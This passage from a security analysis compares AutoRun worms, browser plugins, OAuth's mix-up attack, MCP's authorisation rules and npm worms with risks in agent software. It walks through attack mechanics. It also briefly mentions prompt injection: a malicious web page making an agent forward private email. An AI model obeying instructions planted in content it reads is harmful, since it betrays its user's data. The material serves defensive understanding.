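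AutoRun's exact contribution is unknown because most of these worms had several ways to spread. Conficker could also exploit an old Windows flaw or guess passwords, and an infected computer doesn't normally show which route the worm took. Shostack therefore referred to computers infected with malware that uses AutoRun to propagate, rather than computers "infected because of AutoRun".

Faulhaber and colleagues split each family's infections equally among its known routes. For example, they counted 100 Conficker infections as 25 each through the Windows flaw, guessed passwords, AutoRun on USB drives and AutoRun on network drives. By this rule, AutoRun accounted for 43% of the infections they analysed in the first half of 2011. The equal split is a convention, so the 43% could be far off. The fall after February is better evidence of AutoRun's importance, because it shows what happened when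 Microsoft largely closed the route.

The removal tool's counts also leave out most computers that never installed Windows updates, because the tool comes with those updates. These computers did not get the safer default either, so the fall across all Windows computers was probably smaller than the published one.

### Fewer attacks on protected computers

Computers that already had protection benefited too. Computerworld reports that attempts against computers running Microsoft's antivirus products fell immediately after the update, which Stewart compared to a reduction in second-hand smoke. A colleague explained that fewer infected systems were trying to spread the worms. The contagion model predicts this effect when a safer default lowers the reproduction number. The Japanese post reports that detections by Microsoft's antivirus for businesses fell by about 80%.

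Another count fell much less. Microsoft detected Win32/Autorun, its catch-all name for worms that spread this way, 3.72 million times in the first quarter of 2011 and 3.68 million times in the second. Timing may explain part of the discrepancy, because the update was already out for several weeks of the first quarter. But detections rose again in the last quarter of the year, according to Microsoft's following report, so many infected drives and folders were still in circulation.

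Conficker also survived the safer default, which removed only one of the ways it spread. Microsoft (2012) still detected it on 1.7 million systems in the last quarter of 2011, and attributed its persistence to weak or stolen passwords and unpatched flaws. Its decline in businesses was gradual, with its share of reported threats falling 37% between 2011 and the second half of 2012 (McRee, 2013, *Microsoft's Security Intelligence Report (SIRv14) released*).

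### The exemption for CDs

Microsoft left AutoRun working for CDs and DVDs. Christopher's reason was that malware can't write itself to a finished disc. Shostack added that people burn CDs less often than they insert USB drives, and that Microsoft had not seen malware spread this way in practice. A reader commenting on Cohen's post had disagreed in 2009, naming three malware families that added themselves to the folder of files waiting to be burned. Even so, discs passed between computers far less often than USB drives did, so a worm that depended on discs would have had far fewer chances to spread.

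The exemption also covered USB drives that report themselves as CD drives, because Windows relied on what the hardware reported. Manufacturers that wanted to keep automatic installation adopted this technique, which Shostack described as part of the transition. It eased the change for them, but the new rule then protected users only from drives that reported their type accurately. MCP hosts face a comparable problem when a server describes its own tools.

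### Plugins and the programs behind a web page

Web browsers of the mid-1990s could display little more than text and images. Netscape therefore created a plugin interface, later known as NPAPI, and Microsoft followed in 1996 with ActiveX for Internet Explorer. A page with a video, an animation or a banking form specified the plugin it needed, and the browser loaded that plugin and passed it the page's data.

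Browser plugins consisted of native code, which runs directly on the computer's processor like any installed application. Scripts in a web page run within limits that the browser sets, but a traditional plugin had all the privileges of the person using the computer. It could read that person's files, change settings and start other programs. Internet Explorer's plugins were called ActiveX controls. Before installing one, the browser could show a digital signature identifying its publisher, but a valid signature did not show that the code was safe.

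A criminal needed an implementation bug to attack someone through an honest plugin, whereas AutoRun would start a malicious program even if Windows had no bugs. The plugin interface made such bugs much more serious, since a flaw in a video player could let any page that loaded the player take over the user's account.

Attackers found many such bugs. Faulhaber and colleagues report that Java, which many people had installed as a browser plugin, was the target of between a third and a half of all exploits Microsoft observed in each quarter from mid-2010 to mid-2011. Java also ran outside browsers, so this figure is not for the plugin alone. Exploits of Adobe Flash, the plugin behind most web video and animation, were rarer, but they rose more than 40-fold between the first and second quarters of 2011 because attackers had two new flaws to use. Exploits of all kinds still accounted for only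 about 6% of the infections in the report's analysis, compared with 43% for AutoRun.

### A flaw that Microsoft's library passed on

Many developers built ActiveX controls with Microsoft's Active Template Library (ATL), which played the same role as an SDK does for MCP. On 28 July 2009, Microsoft released emergency fixes for ATL because some of its routines for loading a control's saved data did not check that data properly. A malicious page could supply data that corrupted memory, or could use a control to load another component that Microsoft had set the browser to block. Attackers had already been exploiting a closely related error in one of Microsoft's own video controls, and Microsoft traced that error to a stray character.

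Developers who used ATL compiled its code into their products, so each control still carried its own copy of the flaw after the library was fixed. Every developer had to check which products used the faulty routines, rebuild those that did with the corrected library, and get the new versions to users. Adobe had to do this for Flash Player and Shockwave Player, and Microsoft was still patching its own Windows and Office controls in August and October.

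Microsoft also updated Internet Explorer on 28 July to block the known methods of attack. The update gave some protection to users of thousands of controls whose developers had not yet acted. The browser was a good place for a temporary defence because every page had to go through it to reach a control.

ATL is probably the closest historical parallel to a flaw in an MCP SDK. The previous section's case for shared code assumed that a fix reaches every product quickly. That didn't happen with ATL, because the library's owner published a fix in a day but the products that used it took months to fix. An agent product that bundles an old SDK has the same problem. Host makers may be able to reduce the delay by blocking dangerous messages before they reach a flawed client or server, but they can only block attacks they recognise.

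### How browser makers retired plugins

Browser makers first tried to make plugins safer without removing them. One method was click-to-play, in which the browser shows an empty box and runs the plugin only after the user clicks it. In January 2013, Mozilla announced that Firefox would use click-to-play for every plugin except current versions of Flash. Click-to-play stops a page from silently attacking a visitor through a plugin hidden in an advertisement. It does little to protect someone who clicks because they expect a video, and Vista's AutoPlay menu had the same weakness.

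Sandboxing protected users without relying on their judgement. Google and Adobe rebuilt Flash around a new interface, and by August 2012 Chrome on Windows ran it in a sandbox with few privileges. An attacker who exploited a flaw in Flash then needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox. This approach required developers to rewrite their plugins, and many smaller developers lacked the resources Adobe had to do so.

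Removal followed, one browser at a time:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2013 | Google announces that Chrome will drop NPAPI |
| April 2015 | Chrome turns NPAPI off by default |
| July 2015 | Microsoft launches its Edge browser without ActiveX |
| September 2015 | Chrome removes NPAPI completely |
| March 2017 | Firefox drops all NPAPI plugins except Flash |
| July 2017 | Adobe and the main browser makers announce the end of Flash |
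| December 2020 | Adobe stops supporting Flash |

Adobe went further on 12 January 2021, when code it had built into recent versions of Flash Player began blocking all Flash content. By then most sites had moved to the video and animation features of modern browsers. Google reported in 2017 that the share of desktop Chrome users who visited a page with Flash on a given day had fallen from 80% to 17% in three years. Some organisations still missed the deadline despite the long notice. South Africa's tax authority released its own browser in January 2021 so that taxpayers could keep using its Flash forms.

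It is hard to measure how many infections were prevented by removing the plugin interface, because sandboxes, click-to-play and automatic updates arrived in the same years and no large group of otherwise similar users kept the interface for comparison. The plugin case is therefore much better evidence of how long it takes to retire an interface than of how much retiring it helps.

### South Korea's official dependence on ActiveX

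In South Korea, security rules helped keep the weak interface in use. In the late 1990s, US export controls limited the encryption in browsers sold abroad. A Korean government agency developed a stronger cipher, SEED, which banks supplied as a plugin because no browser supported it. The government also set up accredited digital certificates, which customers used to prove their identity, and these needed plugins too. Once Internet Explorer had displaced Netscape, developers had little reason to support anything but ActiveX.

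The United States relaxed its export rules in 2000, which removed the original reason for the arrangement, but by then the arrangement had official backing. Korean regulators required accredited certificates for online banking and expected banks to protect customers' computers. Many banks did so by adding more ActiveX programs to guard the keyboard or act as a firewall. Customers learned to approve every installation request to reach their accounts, and attackers could exploit that habit with a fake request. People who used Macs or other browsers often couldn't bank or shop online at all.

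The rules could have this effect without naming ActiveX. A bank that adopted a safer method on its own had to pay for the work and also risked breaking the regulations. In the migration game from the previous section, that risk is like a fine added to the cost of moving first. Regulators dropped the certificate requirement for online shopping in 2014, after President Park Geun-hye complained that foreign fans of a television drama could not buy the clothes they had seen in it. They dropped the requirement for banking in 2015. A law that took effect in December 2020 ended the certificates' privileged legal status.

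Many Korean banks replaced their ActiveX controls with programs that customers download and install separately. These programs work with any browser, but like ActiveX controls, they are native code with extensive access to the computer, so the change did more to solve the compatibility problem than the security problem.

South Korea also had one of the five highest infection rates in both late 2010 and the second quarter of 2011, according to Faulhaber and colleagues, who left out countries with few reporting computers. This is only weak evidence that compulsory ActiveX did harm, because Turkey was on both lists without a comparable banking system, and the figures don't show how the Korean infections began.

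### One owner or several

Microsoft took 22 months to go from announcing the AutoRun change to distributing it automatically, and infections had fallen by more than half about three months later. More than seven years passed between Google's announcement about NPAPI and the end of Flash. Part of the difference is that Microsoft controlled both the default and the update system that delivered the new one, whereas a browser maker that dropped plugins on its own risked losing users to a browser that still opened their favourite sites. The joint announcement in 2017 reduced that risk by giving everyone the same end date.

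The amount of work each change required also mattered. After the AutoRun update, people could still run a program from a USB stick by opening the folder and double-clicking it. Removing plugins meant that thousands of organisations had to rewrite their websites, and for years browsers had no good substitute for some of what plugins did. That work would have been necessary even if one company had controlled all plugins. Microsoft alone controlled ActiveX, yet it has promised to support Internet Explorer mode in Edge, where ActiveX controls still run, until at least 2029 because companies depend on it.

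Agent software resembles both cases. The maker of a popular host can change a default, such as whether a new server starts without the user's approval, about as directly as Microsoft changed AutoRun, and so can the maker of a package manager that runs install scripts automatically. But no company can update every MCP host, so each change protects only one product's users. A new rule in the MCP specification could reach all of them, but it would depend on many independent developers, as the removal of plugins did. Developers would adopt the rule faster if they already had a safer way to do the same work, as they did with web video.

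## OAuth and the authorisation rules of agent protocols

OAuth is part of agent software, whereas AutoRun and browser plugins are only parallels to it. The standard lets a user authorise one application to act on their account with another service without giving it the password. MCP's maintainers adopted OAuth in March 2025 instead of designing their own login system. This gave them the benefit of more than a decade of security research, but it also brought in a weakness that researchers had described nine years earlier.

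### From the user's approval to the access token

Before OAuth, a budgeting app that wanted to read someone's bank transactions had to ask for the bank password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) notes that the app had to store the password and got far more access than it needed. The user could cut the app off only by changing the password, which also cut off every other app that used it.

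With OAuth, the app receives an access token instead, which is a credential with limited permissions. Suppose a user wants a scheduling agent to read her work calendar. The agent app is the client, and the calendar provider runs an authorisation server, the login service that asks for her approval. The usual flow has seven steps:

1. The app registers with the provider in advance. It receives a public client ID, and sometimes a client secret, and it gives the web address to which the provider should return users.
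2. The user clicks "connect calendar". The app sends her browser to the login service with the client ID, the return address, the permissions it wants (its scope) and a random value called `state`. It also invents a one-time secret and sends a hash of it, a fingerprint that doesn't reveal the secret.
3. She logs in on the provider's own page and approves the request. The app never sees her password.
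4. The login service checks the return address against the registered one, then sends her browser there with a temporary code. This check stops an attacker from having the code delivered to another site.
5. The app checks that `state` is the value it gave this browser. Otherwise an attacker could make her browser complete a connection to the attacker's account, and her agent might write her appointments into the attacker's calendar.
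6. The app sends the code directly to the login service, with the one-time secret and any client secret. The service checks that the code belongs to this app, that nobody has used it and that the one-time secret matches the hash. Someone who has only copied the code can't redeem it.
7. The login service returns an access token, which the app presents with each request. The calendar service should check that the token is meant for it and covers the requested action.

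The one-time secret, called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), was added to OAuth later. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) requires it for apps that can't keep a client secret, such as programs on a user's own computer, and recommends it for most others.

Most access tokens work for whoever holds them. After a user approves an app once, it may go on using her account for months, because many login services also issue a refresh token that the app can exchange for new access tokens.

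### A framework with many options

Work on OAuth began at Twitter in November 2006 (Manico, *OAuth*, 2015). Version 1.0 required apps to sign each request cryptographically, which many developers found hard to get right. OAuth 2.0, published in October 2012, dropped the signatures and relied on encrypted web connections instead.

The new version offered four ways to get a token. Besides the flow above, an app could receive the token directly through the browser, collect the user's password and exchange it for a token, or get a token for its own account with no user involved. Client secrets were optional, `state` was only recommended, and each provider could decide how apps registered. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, called the result a framework and warned in the document that it was "likely to produce a wide range of non-interoperable implementations".

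OAuth 2.0's lead author, Eran Hammer, resigned a few months before publication. He had worked on the document for three years and more than two dozen drafts, and he blamed an accumulation of compromises rather than any single problem (Hammer, 2012). He complained, among other things, that tokens no longer had to be tied to the app that received them. He expected developers with a deep understanding of web security to build secure systems with OAuth 2.0, but wrote that in the hands of most developers it was "likely to produce insecure implementations" (quoted in Manico).

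The case for flexibility was also strong. Large providers needed one scheme for websites, phone apps, televisions and background programs. For example, browsers at the time made it difficult for a script on one site to contact another, and sending tokens through the browser worked within that limit. A stricter standard might have excluded some of these uses, and their developers might have kept collecting passwords. By 2016, OAuth let billions of users log in or share data at millions of sites, according to *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0* (Fett, Küsters and Schmitz, 2016).

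Flexibility also made OAuth easier to repair. Apps must ignore any value in a response that they don't recognise, so a login service can add a protection without breaking old apps. But those apps can then keep working without the protection.

### Mistakes in using OAuth and flaws in the standard

Early studies tested sites that already used OAuth. Fett and colleagues list several, including a 2012 study that covered three login providers and 96 client sites, and a later automated study that covered four providers and 500 sites. In 2015 Shernan and colleagues checked the 10,000 most visited sites and found that about a quarter of those using OAuth appeared to lack the protection in step 5. The standard already required protection against this attack, so these were implementation bugs. But it only recommended `state`, the usual way to provide that protection, and this probably made the bugs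 more common.

Testing sites is a poor way to find flaws in the standard, because a site can follow every rule and still be unsafe. Fett and colleagues instead built a mathematical model of the web. Browsers and servers exchange symbolic messages, and the attacker can send anything it can derive from the messages it has received. The model assumes perfect cryptography, so only someone with the right key can decrypt a message. It allows any number of apps, login services and browsers, any of which the attacker can take over, and all four ways of getting a token can be in use at once.

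The researchers tried to prove that OAuth was secure in this model and found four attacks where the proof failed. The simplest exploited the way a login service sends the browser back to the app. The standard allowed any kind of web redirect, treating the choice as "an implementation detail". A redirect with status code 307 makes the browser resend the form the user has just submitted, including the password. A login service could therefore follow the standard and still send its users' passwords to a malicious app.

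### The mix-up attack

The mix-up attack exploits apps that work with several login services. Suppose the scheduling agent can connect to any calendar provider, including one that an attacker runs:

1. The user asks to connect to the attacker's service. The app records this choice and sends her browser to the attacker's login service.
2. The attacker immediately forwards the browser to an honest provider's login service, using the app's public client ID there and the `state` value from the app.
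3. The user logs in and approves, or sees no prompt because she has approved the app before. The honest provider sends her browser back to the app with a code.
4. The `state` value is correct, and nothing in the response identifies the login service that issued the code. The app therefore assumes that the code came from the attacker's service and sends it there to redeem it.
5. If the app has no client secret, the attacker can exchange the code for a token to the user's real calendar.

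PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the app sends the attacker its one-time secret along with the code. A client secret blocks the direct exchange in step 5, but in the 2016 analysis the attacker could still insert the stolen code into a new login and access the app as the victim.

A careful user might notice the wrong login page in step 3. In the main version of the attack, the user chooses the honest provider and sees the page she expects, but the attacker must alter her first, unencrypted messages, for example over shared Wi-Fi. Fett and colleagues reproduced the mix-up on two existing software packages.

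They fixed this by having each login service include its identity in the response, so that the app can check that the response came from the expected service. With this and the other repairs, they proved that an attacker can't get at data that a provider makes available to an honest app, or log in to that app as the user. The exceptions are cases in which the attacker controls the provider, the user's browser or an app to which the user has given the password. They also proved that an app can't end up connected to an account the user didn't choose, but this proof covers only attackers who don't control the network.

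The proof assumes that everyone follows the recommended security practices, such as using a fresh `state` value for each login. The model also leaves out token expiry and revocation, and gives every app full access to the user's data. The last simplification matters for agents because a narrow scope is one of the main ways to limit what an agent can do with an account.

### Attacks that a correct login does not stop

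The proof covers only honest apps, but two of the best-known OAuth incidents involved a malicious app and a compromised one.

On 3 May 2017, Gmail users received an invitation to open a shared document. The link led to Google's real login service, which asked whether an attacker's app, named "Google Docs", could read and manage their email and contacts. When a user approved, the app sent the same invitation to the user's contacts, so it spread by contagion. Google removed the app within about an hour and said it had affected fewer than 0.1% of Gmail users. Gmail had more than a billion users, so that could still mean about a million people.

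Every check in the flow could succeed, because the user had approved the app. The weakness was that an app could register under almost any name. In 2011, a participant on the OAuth working group's mailing list had warned of phishing through misleading app names.

From 8 to 18 August 2025, attackers used tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, to export data from many Drift customers' Salesforce accounts. The customers had connected Drift to these accounts, which hold their sales and support records. Google's threat researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Salesloft's investigators later found that the attackers had access to the company's GitHub account months earlier and had taken the tokens from Drift's cloud systems.

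Each customer had given Drift access, so the harm could reach all of them even if they shared no flaw and had no connection to one another. It also spread beyond Salesforce because customers had pasted other credentials into support messages. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data.

To make stolen tokens harder to use, Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend tokens that work only for an app that can prove it holds a particular key. This helps less if attackers reach the app's own systems, where they may be able to steal the key too. The login company Okta reported that it escaped the Drift theft with a simpler restriction, accepting Drift's token only from approved network addresses.

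### Repairs to the standard

The IETF's working group had drafted a fix for the mix-up attack by July 2016, but the standard did not appear until March 2022. *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Issuer Identification* (RFC 9207; Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett, 2022) defines a value called `iss`, for issuer. The login service includes its own web address in the response as `iss`, and the app must reject the response if the address is not the one it expects.

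The long wait probably did limited harm at first. An app that uses only one login service is not vulnerable to a mix-up, and many apps used a few large providers that users had good reason to trust. But an app becomes vulnerable as soon as it adds a second service, and its developer may not realise that it now needs a new check.

RFC 9700, published by Lodderstedt and colleagues in January 2025, requires apps that use more than one login service to have some defence against mix-up attacks. It also bans the OAuth option in which users give the app their password, and discourages sending tokens through the browser. Lodderstedt and colleagues explain that OAuth's designers assumed a developer would know the address of every login service when setting up the app, but apps now often establish relationships with login services while running.

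OAuth 2.1 is meant to combine the separate fixes to OAuth 2.0 in one document and remove the options that proved insecure. It is still a draft. Hardt and colleagues published version 16 in September 2026, and the working group aims to submit it for final review in December 2026. MCP has based its authorisation rules on the draft since March 2025.

### MCP's authorisation rules by version

MCP went from having no authorisation rules to a fairly detailed set in 20 months:

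| Specification | Main changes to authorisation |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorisation rules |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 for remote servers |
| June 2025 | Separation of tool servers from login services, and tokens requested for a named server |
| November 2025 | A new preferred way for clients to identify themselves, and permissions requested in stages |
| July 2026 | Checks on which login service sent a response, and deprecation of the older registration method |

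Under the March 2025 rules, the MCP server also acted as the login service, which worked poorly for companies with a central login system. The June revision reclassified MCP servers as resource servers, which accept tokens but do not issue them (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Each server now publishes the address of its login service.

The same release required clients to specify which server a token is for. Suppose a user connects an agent to a company's document server and to a malicious weather server that lists the same login service. If the login service issues a token that isn't tied to one server, the weather server can receive it and use it to read the documents. If the token is tied to the weather server, the document server can reject it, but only if it checks which server the token is for. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, says many clients still don't specify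 the server and many servers still don't check. Scans of live servers are better evidence of how common these omissions are.

The November release of the Model Context Protocol (2025) added a way for servers to ask for more permissions as a task requires them. An agent can begin with permission to read a calendar and ask for permission to change it only when the user wants to move a meeting.

In its July 2026 changelog, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project ties a client's credentials to the login service that issued them. If a server switches to another login service, the client has to register again, so a compromised server can't collect the old credentials by pointing the client to an attacker's login service.

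### How an unknown client identifies itself

Step 1 of the OAuth flow assumes that the app's developer has registered with the provider. This works for an app that uses five providers, but the developer of an MCP host can't register in advance with every login service its users might choose.

MCP first relied on Dynamic Client Registration, an existing OAuth extension. The client sends the login service its name and return addresses, and the service creates a record and replies with a new client ID. Nobody has to approve the request. If 50,000 people install the same desktop host and connect it to one service, that service may have to store 50,000 registrations for a single product. It also has to accept registrations from strangers, any of whom can use the name of a well-known host, as the 2017 attacker did with "Google Docs".

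Since November 2025, the preferred method has been the Client ID Metadata Document. The developer publishes a small file online, and its web address serves as the client ID. The Model Context Protocol maintainers' proposal requires the file to contain that address, the client's name and its permitted return addresses. The login service fetches the file when it encounters the client. All 50,000 installations can share one ID, and an attacker can't publish a file on the genuine developer's website.

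An attacker can still register a similar domain and put any name in the file, so the login service should show users the domain as well as the name. The method is also weaker for programs on a user's own computer, because their return address points to that computer and another program there may be able to pose as the genuine client. Login services also have to fetch files from addresses that strangers supply, which creates a new risk that they will be tricked into contacting private systems.

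The Model Context Protocol maintainers deprecated Dynamic Client Registration in July 2026 but kept it for login services that don't support the documents that replace it. Removing it at once would have cut clients off from those services. In their release post, the maintainers say a future version will drop it, though their deprecation policy doesn't allow this for at least a year. Some login services may be waiting for the replacement to be finalised, since it was still a draft in the spring of 2026, according to the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)* page.

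### How the mix-up defence reached MCP

When they announced the trial version of the July release, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers wrote that mix-up attacks are more prevalent in MCP because one client connects to many servers. Each server can name its own login service, so an attacker who persuades someone to add a server also chooses a login service for the client to use.

In another OAuth defence, the app uses a different return address for each login service. According to the proposal behind the July rule, this is impossible with Client ID Metadata Documents, because every login service reads the same file. The Model Context Protocol maintainers therefore chose `iss`, which clients must now check. This requirement came ten and a half years after Fett and colleagues published their analysis.

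Most of that delay came before MCP existed. MCP accounts for the 16 months between adopting OAuth and requiring the check. The defence was already a standard when MCP adopted OAuth, and RFC 9700 had made protection mandatory two months earlier. The OAuth 2.1 draft also covers mix-up, so a developer who followed MCP's references closely could have added the check sooner. Developers who relied on an SDK would have had the check only if its maintainers had included it.

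The July rule also leaves a gap, although the release post describes it as closing the hole. The changelog requires a client to check `iss` only if it is present, and sending it is only a SHOULD for login services. If an honest service omits it, a mix-up can still succeed. The client treats the attacker's service as the one it is dealing with, so the attacker can claim that this service doesn't support `iss`, and the client has no reason to reject the response. Even a client that follows the rules therefore can't protect its user from this attack unless the honest service sends `iss`.

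The maintainers chose the weaker wording because not every login service sends `iss`, and a strict rule would have stopped clients from connecting to those that don't. According to the Model Context Protocol authorisation rules, a later version is expected to make `iss` mandatory. Unlike in the migration game, a client can add the check now with little effort and without losing any connections, but it gains nothing until the login services it uses send `iss`.

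At an IETF meeting in March 2026, the security researcher Kaixuan Luo objected that requiring `iss` would not stop mix-up attacks on its own (IETF, *OAuth WG Meeting Minutes*, 2026). Luo co-wrote *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026), a draft that describes a broader form of the attack on agent platforms where the public can contribute tools.

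On some of these platforms, a tool's author enters the addresses of its login service by hand. An attacker could enter an honest provider's identity but the attacker's own address for redeeming codes. The identity check would succeed, but the client would send the code to the attacker. Würtele and colleagues consider `iss` a sufficient defence only under certain conditions, one of which is that the client looks up these addresses from the login service's verified identity. MCP's discovery rules point clients towards this lookup, so the danger is greater on platforms that also support manually configured tools.

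### What MCP gained and inherited

Adopting OAuth was probably a better choice for MCP than inventing a replacement, even though MCP inherited OAuth's old weaknesses along with its mature protections. The 2016 analysis found its four attacks on OAuth 2.0 more than three years after the standard was published, when it already had a very large user base. A new protocol would have had flaws of its own, and far fewer researchers would have been looking for them. Many providers also ran OAuth login services already, and OAuth let users withdraw an agent's access without changing their passwords.

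The weaknesses came partly from OAuth's options and partly from the way MCP uses OAuth. MCP depends on connections between clients and servers whose developers have never dealt with each other, a situation OAuth's designers did not plan for. MCP's authorisation rules are also optional and don't apply to the stdio transport. Local servers usually take their credentials from the computer's settings instead, often as a long-lived key a user has pasted into a file.

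Würtele and colleagues describe another weakness, in brokers that connect many apps to a provider under a single client ID. Once a user has approved the broker's request on behalf of one app, a malicious app can use the same broker, and the provider will recognise an approved client and issue a token without asking the user again. The draft would require brokers either to register each app separately or to show their own approval screen for each one. Separate registration takes more work, while the extra screen may require the user to approve the same connection twice.

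OAuth also doesn't check whether an agent is using its permission as the user intended. If instructions on a malicious web page cause an agent to forward private email, the mail service still receives a valid token from an approved app. Narrow permissions limit the damage, and MCP's staged requests make them more practical. But more stages mean more prompts, and users may come to approve them all, as South Korean bank customers did with ActiveX.

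## Package registries and malware that spreads through them

The Drift theft exposed hundreds of companies because one supplier held their access tokens. Stolen publishing credentials for a package registry, a public catalogue of ready-made code, can cause wider damage. A thief can use them to send new code to everyone who installs the affected packages, and that code can search each computer for more publishing credentials. Since September 2025, a series of worms has spread through the npm registry this way. Many agent tools also come from npm. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a security survey of MCP servers, reports that developers distribute servers that run on the user's own computer mainly as npm and Python packages.

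### How one install brings in many packages

Most packages rely on others, which npm fetches automatically. Express, a popular framework for web servers, brought in 47 other packages when Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019), in *Small World with High Risks*, studied the registry. An install works roughly like this:

1. npm reads the package's list of dependencies (the packages it needs) and the versions of each that it accepts.
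2. It chooses a version of each dependency, normally the newest one allowed, then reads that package's own list, and continues until nothing is missing.
3. It downloads everything and records the exact versions in a lock file, so that later installs of the same project can repeat the selection.
4. Until July 2026, it also ran any install scripts that came with the packages.

An install script is a command that a package's author sets to run during installation, for instance to compile code for the user's processor. It runs with the user's permissions, so it can read the user's files even if they never use the package. The old default ran these scripts automatically, much as Windows AutoRun started programs that users had not asked to run.

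Security fixes and malware spread through package registries in the same way. He, Vasilescu and Kästner explain in *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) that a package can accept a range of versions of a dependency, such as anything from 1.2.0 up to but not including 2.0.0. The next fresh install picks up a newly published version 1.2.1, whether it contains a maintainer's security fix or an attacker's malware.

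### How concentrated the dependencies are

Zimmermann and colleagues measured how far a problem in one package could spread. They used npm's records of every release up to April 2018, covering 676,539 packages, and linked each package to the ones it depended on. A package's reach is the number of other packages that depend on it, directly or through a chain. For example, if a chart library uses a colour library, which uses a maths library, the maths library has a reach of two. Anyone who installs the chart library also has to trust the other two.

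The average package had 2.8 direct dependencies, but installing it brought in about 80 packages from about 40 maintainers, the people who can publish new versions. The five packages with the greatest reach each affected 134,774 to 166,086 others, or 20% to 25% of the registry.

To estimate what several compromised accounts could do together, the researchers started with the maintainer who had the greatest reach and kept adding whoever reached the most additional packages. Twenty maintainers were enough to reach more than half of all packages. This method doesn't always find the best combination, so an attacker might need fewer. The concentration also helps defenders, as expected from the network models. The researchers calculated that vetting about 140 of the more than 150,000 maintainers would halve the risk from compromised accounts.

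Reach measures potential damage. It counts every package downstream, including those that nobody uses and those that might not accept the bad version, and it leaves out applications that aren't on the registry. The paper's average reach of about 230 is also doubtful. By the paper's own definitions, it should equal the 80 packages that an average install has to trust, because both averages count the same pairs of packages.

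*Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of about 1.08 million packages from a 2023 copy of the npm registry. About 61% depended on at least one other package, and 22% had a known vulnerability somewhere among their dependencies. Of the 1,515 vulnerabilities in the study, seven accounted for a quarter of all cases and 23 for half. On average, a vulnerability became public about 19 days after a fix was available, so much of the remaining exposure probably comes from packages that still use old versions of their dependencies. These are inherited flaws, like those the faulty ActiveX library caused.

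Finished applications can have far more dependencies than the average package. About a quarter of the GitHub projects that He and colleagues sampled had at least 498 dependencies, including indirect ones.

One common precaution is to pin each direct dependency to an exact version. In a simulation of a year of updates, He and colleagues found that pinning did little to reduce exposure to malicious releases, because a pinned package may still accept a range of versions for its own dependencies. Pinning increased exposure in projects with 498 or more dependencies. The researchers attribute the increase to how npm resolves dependencies, since it can install several versions of one package when other packages require different ones.

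A lock file pins the version of every dependency, but a package can't pass its lock file on to the people who install it. Coordinated action worked better in the simulations, where pinning dependencies in 100 carefully chosen packages cut the average spread of malicious updates by nearly 30%. The reduction could reach 75% if npm let packages pass on their pinned versions.

### The removal of left-pad

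In March 2016, the developer of left-pad, a few lines of code that pad text to a given length, removed it from npm after a dispute over another package's name. According to Zimmermann and colleagues, a large percentage of all packages became unavailable because they depended on left-pad directly or indirectly. npm restored the code within hours. Snyk's *npm passes the 1 millionth package milestone! What can we learn?* recounts that npm also tightened its rules on removing packages.

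When left-pad's developer removed it from npm in 2016, the damage came entirely from the number of packages that needed it, since there was no attack and no flaw in the code. The growth in indirect dependencies paused around the same time, perhaps because other developers became more cautious. Zimmermann and colleagues found the same pause when they left out all of that developer's packages, so the removals alone don't explain it, but they could only speculate that left-pad was the cause. The average number of maintainers each package relied on still almost doubled in the three years to 2018.

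### The Shai-Hulud worms

The npm worms spread from one victim to the next through stolen publishing credentials. According to Microsoft's analysis of one outbreak, when a developer or an automated build server installs an infected package, the install script searches the machine for passwords and tokens. If it finds a token that can publish to npm, the worm adds itself to every package the token covers and publishes each as a minor update. Other projects can then install the update if their version ranges allow it. The packages keep working, so victims have little reason to suspect anything.

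GitHub, which owns npm, learned of the first such worm, Shai-Hulud, on 14 September 2025. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* reports the removal of more than 500 compromised packages. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* counts 195 packages with over 500 malicious versions in total, so GitHub's figure probably refers to versions. npm also began blocking uploads that contained known traces of the worm.

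A second version in November 2025 infected 796 packages with more than 20 million weekly downloads, according to figures from the security company Datadog in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). If it could neither spread nor send out stolen data, it could destroy files in the user's home directory, though the analysis doesn't show how often that happened. On 11 May 2026, attackers took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of web development tools, according to Halting Problems' *Mini Shai-Hulud Self-Propagating Software Supply Chain Worm*.

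The outbreak with the most detailed public timeline is ChainDrop, which began on 4 August 2026 after an attacker took over one maintainer's GitHub account. The maintainer's packages included keyv, a widely used tool for storing data. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, gives the sequence:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:02 | The attacker adds the worm to keyv's source code |
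| 09:35 | keyv's own release process publishes the infected version |
| 09:38 | The worm appears in another publisher's package |
| 10:17 | Someone raises the first public alarm |
| 10:39 | npm starts removing infected versions |
| About 11:15 | npm makes a safe version of keyv the default again |
| 13:20 | The count reaches 444 packages and 2,212 versions |
| 18:10 | Safe versions have replaced all 11 of the first maintainer's infected packages, but at least two other packages are still infected |

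The worm reached the other 433 packages by itself. About four fifths of them became infected at or after 10:39, by which time npm had already started removing infected packages. Removing an infected package protects people who haven't installed it, but the attacker can still use the credentials the package has already collected.

The package count makes the worm look more contagious than it was, because one stolen token can give access to all of a company's packages. Five publisher names account for 363 of the 433 packages. The reproduction number R depends on how many new publishers each compromised publisher infects, and the published counts don't show who infected whom.

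Download figures are misleading too. The roughly 154 million weekly downloads of keyv cover all its versions, but the infected one was 6.0.0. A project that accepted only 5.x versions would not have installed it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, detected the worm running in ten separate environments, which is a minimum because no company can see every infected computer.

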